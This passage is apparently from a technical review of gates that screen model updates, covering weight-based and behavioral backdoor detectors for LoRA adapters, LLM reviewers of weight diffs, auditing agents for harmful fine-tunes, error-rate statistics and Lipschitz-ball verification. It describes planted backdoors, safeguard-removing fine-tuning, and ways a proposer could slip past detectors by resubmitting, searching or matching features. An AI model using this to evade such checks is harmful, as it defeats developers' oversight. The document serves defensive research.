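*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reduces the change an adapter makes in one layer to 20 numerical features, five for each of four matrices. It first multiplies the thin matrices together, which removes the irrelevant variation. Most of the features come from the singular values of the product, which measure the strength of the change along its main directions. The table shows how well each type of feature alone separates backdoored from benign adapters, measured by average AUC over the four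 matrices.

| Feature | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the change | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy (how evenly the strength is spread) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis (how extreme the largest entries are) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Size is the weakest feature for all three models, and measures of concentration work considerably better. A classifier trained on all 20 numbers, using roughly 320 benign and 80 backdoored adapters, made no errors on 50 benign and 50 backdoored test adapters per model. When the groups are unequal, d/n₊ + d/n₋ replaces 2d/n in the earlier formula, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Here that sum is only 0.3. Using so few features largely avoids the problem of learning a direction in a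 huge space. However, the attackers in this study didn't try to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the 20 features could look for a backdoor that leaves them unchanged.

Weight features may also fail to transfer between models. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in adapters that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. One statistic, the variation in the size of the change across the adapter's parts, perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned training examples did. Even on the smaller model, the cutoff for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The developer therefore has to know the normal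 variation for each setting, as the calculation with unequal learning rates suggests.

Lelle's behavioral test transferred to the larger model without a new threshold. It runs the adapter on prompts with various added phrases and looks for unusual changes in its answers. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters on the smaller model, with no false alarms. But one of its two statistics failed completely on a different trigger made of common words, so the behavioral test also depends on the developer's guesses about where to look.

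In Bulut's method, a script compares the updated weights with the original ones and lists, on one page, the words that the change affects most. The language model GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a description of what the update should do. The main backdoor made generated code send web requests to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 updates with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. Used as a gate, the method would have a false accept rate of 15% and a true accept rate of 98%, which corresponds to a separation of about 3 if the scores are normal with equal spread.

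The update process changed 100 million parameters, but the useful evidence was in a few rows of the page. When Bulut removed those rows, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47. Removing the same number of other rows left 41 flagged. The useful rows didn't score unusually high on the page's own measure. In one example, the row that revealed the backdoor scored 9.9, while the top rows of clean updates scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The backdoor was recognizable from the row's meaning, a new ending at the place where a host name ends. Knowing what such a change means partly replaces the unsafe examples a trained classifier would need.

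Comparing an update with a similar clean one can also help. In an earlier experiment on the same small model, a language model with direct access to the weights was shown 17 pairs of updates, each with one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored update every time. When it judged updates one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. A matched clean update shows which changes ordinary training produces, but a developer reviewing a real proposal rarely has one.

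Bulut designed the page using known examples of the main backdoor, and GPT-6 Astra detected most other changes less reliably. It flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request, and none of the 12 updates that changed a single character of the host name.

The page also failed on adapters, where GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored updates. The adapters modified only the attention matrices, so the half of the page that covers another part of the last layer was empty. Comparing the models' outputs took little compute and was much more informative. A script ran the original and updated models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the update made more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full updates. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but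 the backdoor still raised the probability of the wrong ending enough to show in the comparison.

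## Gates trained on labelled updates: sample sizes and measured results

Each backdoor detector described so far was tested on only a few dozen unsafe updates. That is enough to show that a detector works, but far too few to measure a false accept rate as low as a gate making thousands of decisions needs.

### How many unsafe examples a low error rate takes

Suppose a gate rejects all n independent unsafe updates in a test. If its false accept rate is δ, the chance of this result is (1 − δ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nδ). At δ = 3/n, that chance is about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the false accept rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 unsafe updates, and the gate has to reject every one. A single false accept raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

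Only unsafe updates count toward n. If 5% of proposals are unsafe, the developer has to label about 600,000 proposals to find 30,000 unsafe ones. These unsafe examples also have to be independent draws from the unsafe updates the gate will screen. Thousands of copies of one backdoor, trained with different random seeds, show only how well the gate detects that backdoor.

The table applies the exact version of this calculation to four of the earlier results.

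| Detector | Backdoored updates accepted | 95% upper bound on the false accept rate | Clean updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 0 of 50 |
| Lelle, weight statistic, smaller model | 0 of 30 | 9.5% | 0 of 4 |
| Bulut, 270-million-parameter model | 7 of 47 | 26% | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut, 1-billion-parameter model | 0 of 9 | 28% | 0 of 27 |

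The lowest bound is nearly 6%. At that rate, the risk sum would reach 1 after 17 decisions.

The bound for Lelle is also optimistic, because the cutoff depends on the same 34 adapters. The separation is unlikely to be luck, since an uninformative score would rank all 30 backdoored adapters above the four clean ones only about once in 46,000 tries. But with only four clean adapters, the false reject rate could be as high as 53%. Bulut avoided the cutoff problem by fixing the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building the test set.

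Much larger collections exist, but even they are too small to establish very low miss rates. PADBench, which Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) describe in *Z-PEFT* as the largest library of backdoored adapters, holds 13,300 adapters, including clean ones. Even if all of them were backdoored and a gate rejected every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about one in 4,400.

The requirement gets stricter as the number of decisions grows. To spread a risk budget B evenly over N decisions, the gate needs a false accept rate of B/N, and confirming that rate takes about 3N/B unsafe examples. For 10,000 decisions, that is 30,000 examples if B is 1 and 600,000 if B is 0.05.

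### Neyman–Pearson classification

Most training methods minimize the overall error rate, which gives false accepts too little weight when unsafe updates are rare. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two normal distributions two standard deviations apart. If these represent safe and unsafe updates, and safe updates are twice as common, minimizing overall error produces a gate that is right 86% of the time but accepts 25.7% of unsafe updates. A stricter threshold accepts only 5% of unsafe updates but is right 74% of the time.

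The problem gets worse as unsafe updates become rarer. If they make up 5% of proposals in the same example, the most accurate gate classifies 96% of updates correctly but accepts 68% of the unsafe ones.

Neyman–Pearson classification instead sets a cap δ* on the false accept rate and maximizes the true accept rate under that cap. If the developer knew both distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the optimal classifier. In practice, the developer must choose the threshold from examples, and the obvious way to do this is unreliable.

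In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, again with a separation of 2. For each data set they chose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate was at most 5%. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, because the observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

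Their solution, which they call an umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces a score. For a gate, the steps are:

1. Split the unsafe examples in half. Train the classifier on one half together with all the safe examples.
2. Score the n unsafe updates in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the kth lowest score, so that the gate accepts only updates that score higher. Choose the smallest k for which the following sum is at most 5%:

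Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − δ*)^j · δ*^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n updates. The sum is the chance that the threshold is too low, meaning that the true false accept rate exceeds δ*. A share δ* of all unsafe updates score above a certain value. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n unsafe scores fall below that value, and each does so with probability 1 − δ*.

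For example, with 500 held-out unsafe updates and a cap of 5%, the threshold may let through 16 of them instead of 25. At a separation of 2, this margin lowers the true accept rate from 64% to about 57%.

The strictest threshold this method can choose is the highest held-out score, with k = n. The sum is then (1 − δ*)ⁿ, which must be at most 5%. The developer therefore needs at least 59 held-out unsafe updates for a cap of 5%, 299 for 1% and 29,956 for one in 10,000, in line with the 3/n rule. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the error guarantee requires no minimum amount of data for training the score. Too little training data only makes the gate reject more safe updates.

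Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same algorithm in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, with a default cap of 10% and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Those settings need only 22 held-out examples, but a 10% cap is far too loose for a gate that makes many decisions.

A developer can use fewer examples by assuming a shape for the distribution and extrapolating into its tail. If unsafe scores are normally distributed, a threshold 3.72 standard deviations above their mean gives a false accept rate of one in 10,000, and a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. But if the scores follow a Laplace distribution, the same threshold accepts 26 in 10,000. A few hundred examples would rarely include enough extreme scores to reveal the mistake.

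### Scrivens's sample-size barrier

Scrivens argues that a shortage of labeled data would limit classifiers even without the theorem on overlap. The argument uses the VC dimension, d_VC, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 10 features, d_VC is 11. According to Scrivens's Proposition 2, a gate whose false accept rate falls as c/nᵖ needs a training set that grows at least in proportion to d_VC · n^(2p).

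The proof starts from a standard result of learning theory. With probability at least 1 − η, a classifier trained on m examples satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((d_VC · ln(2m/d_VC) + ln(2/η))/m)

Scrivens sets the bound equal to half the target error, ε, and solves for m, which gives roughly d_VC/ε². Substituting ε = c/nᵖ gives the claimed requirement.

This reasoning shows how many examples are sufficient, but the proposition is about how many are necessary. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, so a classifier trained on fewer examples can still have an error well below it. A gate that rejects everything is also a counterexample to the proposition as stated, because it meets any schedule without training data.

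The proof also uses overall error in place of the false accept rate. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in the evidence, overall error cannot approach zero, however large the training set, but the developer can still bring the false accept rate toward zero by raising the threshold. Similar lower bounds in learning theory would not repair the proof, because they concern overall error under the least favorable distribution.

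Scrivens's simulation doesn't fill the gap. It gave a logistic regression gate five new labels per step at a separation of 0.5. Scrivens counts all 200 steps as short of data because the formula requires more, and says that the risk sum of 41.17 "diverges". But a sum over 200 steps is always finite. This one means the gate's false accept rate averaged about 21%, which a higher threshold would have reduced. The paper also calls the required growth exponential, although n^(2p) is polynomial.

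A weaker version of the barrier holds if the developer has to confirm the false accept rate without assuming anything about the distributions. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 1/n² at the nth decision takes about 3n² unsafe examples, or 30,000 at the hundredth decision. Ignoring constants, Scrivens's formula gives 1.1 billion examples for the same decision with d_VC = 11.

Even this smaller requirement eventually exceeds any constant supply of labels. Suppose the developer labels k new unsafe updates per decision, and the gate rejects all of them. By the nth decision, the bound on the false accept rate is 3/(kn). The bounds over N decisions sum to about (3/k) · ln N, which grows without limit, so the developer can never confirm that the false accept rates have a finite sum over infinitely many decisions.

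Over a finite run, however, the sum can stay small. With 1,000 labels per decision, the bounds add up to about 0.04 over a million decisions, or 0.24 if they must all hold at once with 95% confidence. By then the developer would have labeled a billion unsafe updates. At a separation of 2, a gate with a false accept rate of one in a billion accepts only about 0.003% of safe updates, so progress would almost have stopped.

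### When the proposer changes

All these estimates assume that future unsafe updates resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a gate always rejects one kind of unsafe update but accepts half of another kind. If the second kind makes up 1% of the unsafe updates in the test, the false accept rate is 0.5%. If the proposer later produces equal numbers of both kinds, the same gate's false accept rate rises to 25%.

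A proposer that learns from the gate's decisions can cause such a shift without intending to deceive. An automated loop might revise each rejected update and submit it again. If every revision of an unsafe update has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions passes. Searching for candidates with high gate scores has the same effect. Retraining the gate on the new proposals may help, but the developer then needs new test examples to measure it.

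An ordinary change in training settings can also invalidate an error estimate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a statistic that measures how strongly an update changes a model's response to each word in its vocabulary, compared with clean updates. The detector flags any update that scores higher than every clean model held out for setting the threshold. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, which tested models of up to about 500 million parameters. But Khilar had measured the false alarm rate under only one set of training settings, and two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

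Rescaling each update to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that comparison. But the comparison included only six clean models, so the false reject rate could still be as high as 39%.

Pitzalis and colleagues trained two detectors on one way of planting a backdoor and tested them on three others, keeping the underlying task the same. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, uses the strength of an adapter's main directions of change in each attention head. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector, uses the full weight changes. The table gives the AUC for the attack used in training and the lowest AUC among the other three.

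| Attack used in training | Z-PEFT, same attack | Z-PEFT, worst new attack | PEFTGuard, same attack | PEFTGuard, worst new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.996 | 0.670 |
| RIPPLES | 0.998 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.998 | 0.722 |
| StyleBkd | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.662 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on the attack they were trained on and much worse on at least one new attack. If the scores for clean and unsafe adapters were normally distributed with equal variance, a gate with an AUC of 0.601 that accepted 1% of unsafe adapters would accept only 2.5% of clean ones. A test on the training attack would have suggested a figure above 95%.

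Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had made no errors in its original study. The method's AUC ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, and it did poorly even on attacks it had trained on. The test may have been unfair, because it used a version with five features instead of 20, and PADBench provides only two of the four attention matrices. But the result suggests that perfect results on one collection of adapters may not carry over to another.

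### Scrivens's experiments with simulated robots

Scrivens tested eighteen classifier configurations on the 240-parameter robot controller described earlier. Fifteen of them paired a standard type of classifier with one of three inputs: the 13 summary features, the 240 parameters, or both. Each trained on 1,000 labeled examples. The table shows six of them.

| Classifier | Evidence | Training accuracy | Sum of false accept rates | Sum of true accept rates |
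|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 features | 56.6% | 81 | 108 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 13 features | 69.3% | 60 | 64 |
| Linear support vector machine | 240 parameters | 75.6% | 49 | 70 |
| Random forest | 240 parameters | 79.5% | 82 | 110 |
| Deep network | 240 parameters | 100% | 52 | 66 |
| Deep network | Both | 100% | 57 | 70 |

The deep network's perfect training accuracy did not carry over to new controllers. If these runs lasted 200 steps, as in a smaller comparison in the same paper, the network that used only the parameters accepted about 26% of unsafe updates and 33% of safe ones. It would therefore have barely reduced the share of unsafe updates, from 81% of those proposed to about 77% of those accepted.

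The other three configurations ran for 500 steps. A small network trained once on 200 examples had a risk sum of 184. A hybrid gate that adjusted its estimate of the safety boundary had a sum of 45 and accepted only 5% of safe updates. Another network, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42, so its risk sum stopped growing at 13.5 and it made no further progress.

Scrivens repeated the comparison with five classifiers on the three simulated-robot benchmarks mentioned earlier: a two-jointed arm (Reacher), a swimming robot (Swimmer) and a running robot (HalfCheetah).

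| Task | Mean separation | Sums of false accept rates | Sums of true accept rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.091 | 46–58 | 54–67 |
| Swimmer | 0.059 | 62–92 | 70–108 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.062 | 146–180 | 139–168 |

On HalfCheetah, all five classifiers accepted a larger share of unsafe updates than of safe ones, so choosing at random would have been slightly better. In these three tasks, "safe" means only that the controller's average reward exceeds a threshold. The results therefore show how well the classifiers predict performance from parameters, which may be easier or harder than predicting dangerous behavior.

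### Why every classifier "failed"

Scrivens rates all these classifiers "fail" because none meets both the risk and the progress condition. But any gate with a constant false accept rate above zero fails by definition, even if safe and unsafe updates don't overlap and the classifier only makes occasional mistakes. The verdict therefore can't be used to infer how much the distributions overlap.

The experiment with controlled separations shows this most clearly. Scrivens generated normally distributed data in 50 dimensions, trained each classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on 5,000. The table compares the best classifier's results with the highest true accept rate that any gate could reach at the same false accept rate.

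| Separation Δ | False accept rate | True accept rate | Best possible true accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 54.7% | 61.5% |
| 1.0 | 28.4% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 1.5 | 22.0% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| 2.0 | 18.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

At separations of 1 and above, the classifiers performed about as well as any gate could, apart from small sampling errors. They still "failed" because their thresholds stayed fixed. At Δ = 2, a false accept rate of 18.5% gives a risk sum of about 92 over 500 decisions. A threshold that lowered the rate to 0.2% would reduce the risk sum to 1, and the best possible gate would then accept 95 of 500 safe updates.

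Scrivens acknowledges that the risk sums diverge because the rates are constant, and uses the theorem to argue that stricter thresholds would stop progress. This argument is reasonable where the theorem's assumptions hold, but the experiments don't test it independently. A more informative experiment would tighten the threshold on a chosen schedule and measure how quickly the true accept rate falls.

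The theory paper comes closer to such a test. Scrivens trained four classifiers on synthetic data and tested each at six false accept rates and three separations. All 72 combinations reached between 52% and 94% of the Hölder bound. The bound is proven, so a result above it would have pointed to a measurement error. More usefully, the results show that trained classifiers can come close to the bound when the data are simple.

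The small mean separations on the robot tasks are also weak evidence of overlap, as the earlier shell example suggests. Suppose safe and unsafe updates have the same average parameters, so their mean separation is zero, but every parameter of the unsafe ones varies 10% more. For a controller with 496 parameters, the average squared lengths of the two kinds of update differ by about three standard deviations, so a gate that measures size would separate them well.

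An update's size probably carried little information in these experiments. Scrivens added noise of the same strength to every controller, so for a controller with this many parameters, the distances from the starting point varied by only about 3%. The experiments also included no adversarial proposals, which Scrivens lists as a limitation, so the measured rates may be lower than they would be with a proposer that searches for updates the gate accepts.

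Giving the gate better evidence helped more than changing the classifier. Scrivens tested three gates based on safe reinforcement learning, which briefly simulated each proposed controller before deciding whether to accept it. Over 200 steps, their false accept rates summed to 17, 34 and 54, and their true accept rates to 49, 108 and 146. If the scores were normal with equal spread, the separations would be about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2. On the same assumptions, none of the fifteen classifiers that saw only parameters or features exceeded 0.43. With full simulations, two of the three gates made no false accepts, because they were in effect running the oracle.

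The same paper tests a ball verifier, a gate that relies on a proof and is the subject of the next section.

### Audits of fine-tuned language models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studies a gate for a more realistic setting. Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data, which can remove the model's safeguards. The gate is an auditing agent that examines a fine-tuned model before release and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10.

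The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight attacks from earlier studies and five harmless data sets. The attacks' training examples looked harmless individually, so content filters did not catch them. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Depending on the experiment, it could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, or write code. It audited each fine-tuned model 20 times with each set of tools.

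The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged when it was allowed to flag 0%, 1% or 5% of the harmless ones.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
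| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus writing code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helped most because the auditor could work out from it what to look for. Many of the attacks did not show up under standard questions, which fits the earlier argument that a gate needs tests that reveal the difference between safe and unsafe updates.

A "false positive" in this study is a harmless fine-tune that the auditor flags, which a gate would wrongly reject. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor with all its tools accepts harmless fine-tunes in 99% of audits, but it also accepts 43.8% of attacks. The odds that an accepted fine-tune is an attack are therefore only 2.3 times lower than before the audit. If 5% of submissions were attacks, about 2.3% of accepted submissions would still be attacks. This threshold mainly protects legitimate customers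 from rejection, and a gate meant to limit risk would have to be stricter.

Detection rates at very low false positive rates can also change sharply with a single audit. Each set of tools had 100 harmless audits, so one false positive is a rate of 1%. Allowing one raises the detection rate with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%.

Repeated audits of the same model measure how consistent the auditor is, but they don't add new kinds of fine-tune to the sample. For estimating how often the auditor would miss a new kind of attack, the sample size is closer to eight than to 160. Even if the auditor had caught all eight attacks every time, and the eight were a random sample of possible attacks, the upper bound on its false accept rate for new attacks would be 31%.

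Some of the false positives may reflect uncertain labels. One data set labelled harmless was in a language with little available training data, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Another contained insecure code for educational purposes. Egler and colleagues accept that the auditor's high scores were sometimes reasonable.

When the auditor could use only the training data and questions, one audit detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A final auditor that reviewed ten such audits, and could investigate further, detected 50.7%. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

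Bulut's more recent experiment used many more clean updates and a stronger reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed a much smaller share of unsafe updates than Egler and colleagues' auditor, but only on a very small model and for the backdoor that had guided the method's design. When another language model proposed new kinds of hidden rule, the reviewer flagged only 2 of 16 harmful updates.

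The results also depended on the reviewer. A smaller open-weight model flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates. A simple script that read the same page had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on updates it should and shouldn't flag) of 88.8%, which was not significantly different statistically from GPT-6 Astra's 92.8%.

Bulut also shows that the correct label can depend on more than the weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the same 47 updates when the description of the requested update listed the redirect as intended. A classifier given only the weights would have to label both cases the same way, so a developer who labels training examples also needs to record what each update was supposed to do.

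## Proving an update safe instead of classifying it

A verification gate accepts an update only if it has a proof that the update satisfies a stated safety property. It needs no unsafe examples, and if the proof is correct, it never accepts an update that violates the property. But it may reject many safe updates because no proof is available, and the stated property may leave out much of what the developer cares about.

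### The ball verifier

The gate that Scrivens calls a ball verifier is the distance rule described earlier, which accepts only small changes to a model that is safe with some margin. For the simulated robot, it works as follows:

1. Simulate a controller with parameters θ₀ on a fixed list of start and target positions.
2. Record the safety margin m, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle at any moment in these runs.
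3. Find a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the parameters a distance s from θ₀ shifts the robot's path by at most L·s at any moment.
4. Set the radius r = m/L.
5. Accept a proposed controller θ only if its distance from θ₀, ‖θ − θ₀‖, is less than r.

At every moment, the accepted controller's path differs from the original path by at most L·‖θ − θ₀‖, which is less than L·r = m. The original path stays at least m away from every obstacle, so by the triangle inequality the accepted controller's path stays at least m − L·‖θ − θ₀‖ away, which is more than zero. The accepted controller therefore hits nothing on the listed runs, and the gate didn't have to simulate it.

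The proof holds only if L is an upper bound on the ratio of path change to parameter change. In the main experiment, Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 small changes to the controller and multiplying the largest ratio by 2.5. This gave L = 44.57 and, with a margin of 0.326, a radius of 0.0073. A change that Scrivens didn't try could have a ratio above L, so the claim of zero false accepts relies on an estimate. Scrivens also derives provable values of L from the controller's equations, but these give much smaller radii.

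### How small an update has to be

Suppose the proposer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of d parameters. As in the earlier calculations of an update's size, nearly all updates then have a length close to σ√d when d is large. The gate accepts an update with probability

P(χ²_d < r²/σ²)

where χ²_d is the sum of d squared standard normal variables. With 240 parameters, the gate accepts about 99% of updates if σ√d is 10% below the radius, and about 2% if it is 10% above. The proposer therefore has to keep σ below roughly r/√d. Even if the radius stayed constant, the permitted noise per parameter would shrink as 1/√d.

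The robot experiment tested the classifiers on updates with σ = 0.01. Their typical length was 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius, so the formula gives an acceptance probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁸. Scrivens ran the ball verifier for 200 steps at this scale, and it accepted no updates.

Scrivens then lowered σ to 0.00033, and the gate accepted all 500 updates with no false accepts. (The figure of about half mentioned earlier comes from an appendix and doesn't fit a radius of 0.0073.) All 500 updates were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well, and the run doesn't measure the ball verifier's false accept rate.

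Scrivens nevertheless compares these 500 acceptances with the classifier ceiling of 15, at a separation of 1 and a risk budget of 1, and reports a 33-fold advantage. That ceiling assumes that unsafe updates keep arriving, whereas the ball verifier received practically none.

The smaller updates also change the model less. Each is about 30 times shorter, and steps in random directions partly cancel, so it takes roughly 900 of them to move the model as far as one larger update.

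A gate with a proven L would probably have rejected all 500 of the smaller updates too. Their typical length was 0.0051, while the provable radius for another 240-parameter controller was 0.0021. The gap between the estimated and provable radius is wider for larger controllers. The last two columns of the table divide each radius by √d.

| Parameters d | Estimated radius | Provable radius | Largest σ, estimated | Largest σ, provable |
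|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 | 0.0069 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 | 0.0000033 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 0.00000024 |

Scrivens reports that, with the estimated radii, the permitted noise falls as d^(−0.54), close to the 1/√d limit. With the provable radii, it falls roughly as d^(−1.5), because the provable L grows from 54 to 6,533. The estimated L stays between 6 and 11, which suggests that the controllers' real sensitivity hardly changes and that the proof method gets looser. A tighter method might recover much of the loss.

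### Is a verifier a different kind of gate?

Scrivens concludes that safety gates "should be built on verification, not classification", because the ball verifier accepts some safe updates with a false accept rate of zero, which no classifier can do under absolute continuity.

But the ball verifier is itself a binary classifier whose only feature is the update's distance from θ₀. The limit doesn't apply to it because no unsafe update lies within distance r, so absolute continuity, which the limit requires, fails for this feature.

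Scrivens defines classifiers as rules that use a short list of features but lets verifiers use the full parameters, so the argument compares gates that use different information. Scrivens also writes that both gates operate on the same distributions and that the theorem covers any binary gate on them. If so, the theorem would also rule out the ball verifier.

A trained classifier that received the distance from θ₀ and used r as its cutoff would make exactly the same decisions, but without a proof that the cutoff is safe. If it rejected all of 10,000 unsafe test updates, the developer could conclude only that its false accept rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A proof lowers that bound to zero for any number of decisions, without any test updates. This is a major advantage when the developer has to judge a long sequence of updates, but only if a region free of unsafe updates exists and the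 developer can prove where it is.

### Chaining balls together

A single ball can contain an endless sequence of accepted updates, which formally satisfies the progress condition. But all of them stay within distance r of θ₀, so the robot's path never moves by more than m. Scrivens followed a controller's performance gradient inside one ball and raised its performance by 2.95% in 200 steps. By then the controller had moved 95% of the radius away from θ₀, the most the experiment allowed.

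To go further, the gate has to move the center of the ball and take new measurements there. Suppose it moves to an accepted controller at distance s from θ₀. The old proof guarantees the new center only a margin of m − L·s. Dividing by L gives a new radius of r − s, so the new ball lies entirely inside the old one. The gate can reach controllers outside the old ball only if it simulates the new center and finds a larger margin than the guaranteed one, or a smaller L.

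In Scrivens's chaining procedure, the gate measures the margin and estimates L at the current center, then accepts proposals within the resulting radius. After a fixed number of steps, it simulates the best accepted controller to confirm that it is safe and makes it the next center. The table shows three experiments with ten centers each. The margins and radii come from single runs, and the last column covers five random seeds.

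| Task | Margin, first to last center | Radius, first to last center | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 | Performance up 10.4%, no false accepts |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | Reward up 4.31, no false accepts |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | Reward up 3.21, false accepts in one seed |

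On the plain arm task, "safe" means an average reward of at least −20, so a higher reward is safer by definition. Scrivens nevertheless calls it remarkable that the margin grew as the arm improved. When Scrivens added obstacles, performance and safety conflicted. The reward stopped improving after the sixth center, and the radius kept shrinking.

Chaining doesn't guarantee unlimited progress, because the radii can shrink. If each radius is at most half the previous one, even an endless chain covers a total distance of no more than twice the first radius. Scrivens accepts that the margin can shrink to zero when the best-performing controllers lie close to the safety boundary.

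In the seed with false accepts, the gate accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks (1.5%). A correct proof would have allowed none. The most likely cause is that the estimated L was too low near an obstacle. The error rate is small for a single decision, but the false accepts show that multiplying a sampled value by 2.5 doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

### Tests on language models

For GPT-2, Scrivens defined an update as safe if it kept the model's perplexity below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. All 50 sampled updates inside a ball of radius 2.53 stayed below this limit, while 8 of the 100 sampled outside it did not.

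Scrivens got the radius of 2.53 by capping it at half the length of the parameter vector. The formula m/L, with a margin of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168, gives a radius of about 97. The eight unsafe updates lay more than 1.5 capped radii, or about 3.8, from the center. If any of them lay within 97, a ball with the calculated radius would have accepted it, and the estimate of L was too low. The experiment therefore supports the cap more than the method.

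The second test fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. The gate accepted steps inside the current ball without a check. When a step left the ball, the gate tested the model on a set of adversarial prompts before moving the ball's center. These are the two runs mentioned earlier, for which Scrivens used different sets of prompts.

| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted inside a ball | 158 | 151 |
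| Checks on the prompts | 42 | 49 |
| Failed checks | 0 | 20 |
| Final model | Judged safe | Judged unsafe |

In the first run, the model moved 234 times the radius of a single ball. Scrivens concludes from the second run that the guarantee of zero false accepts doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. But that run ended with a model that failed the gate's own safety check.

The margin may be part of the problem. Scrivens sets it at 1.0, apparently the full range of the safety score, although the final model counted as unsafe with a score of 0.98. A margin of 0.02 would make the radius 50 times smaller. The estimate of L could also be far too low. If the score is the share of prompts that the model handles safely, it changes in jumps, so small test changes around the center could show no effect until a prompt fails.

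Scrivens also derives a formula for L in transformers, the type of network both models use. In the derivation, each layer's constant includes how much all later layers can amplify a change. The final proposition leaves out this amplification, and the radii in Scrivens's table match the version without it. Even without the amplification, the calculated ball for a model with 28 layers has room for only about two fine-tuning steps. If every later layer could double a change, the radius for the first layer would be about 134 million (2²⁷) times smaller. Scrivens describes computing a usable bound for large language models as the key open problem.

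### Wider certified regions

A ball allows the same movement in every direction, so the most sensitive parameter limits all the others. Suppose behavior changes by 100 units per unit of one parameter and by 1 unit per unit of another, and the margin is 1. The ball's radius is then about 0.01. A box could allow the first parameter to move by 0.005 and the second by 0.5, since 100 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. This gives the second parameter 50 times as much room as the ball does.

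Scrivens finds a similar effect when only one group of parameters may change. In the 240-parameter controller, the time constants determine how quickly the internal state responds. When only these may change, the safe radius is 37 times the radius for the full network.

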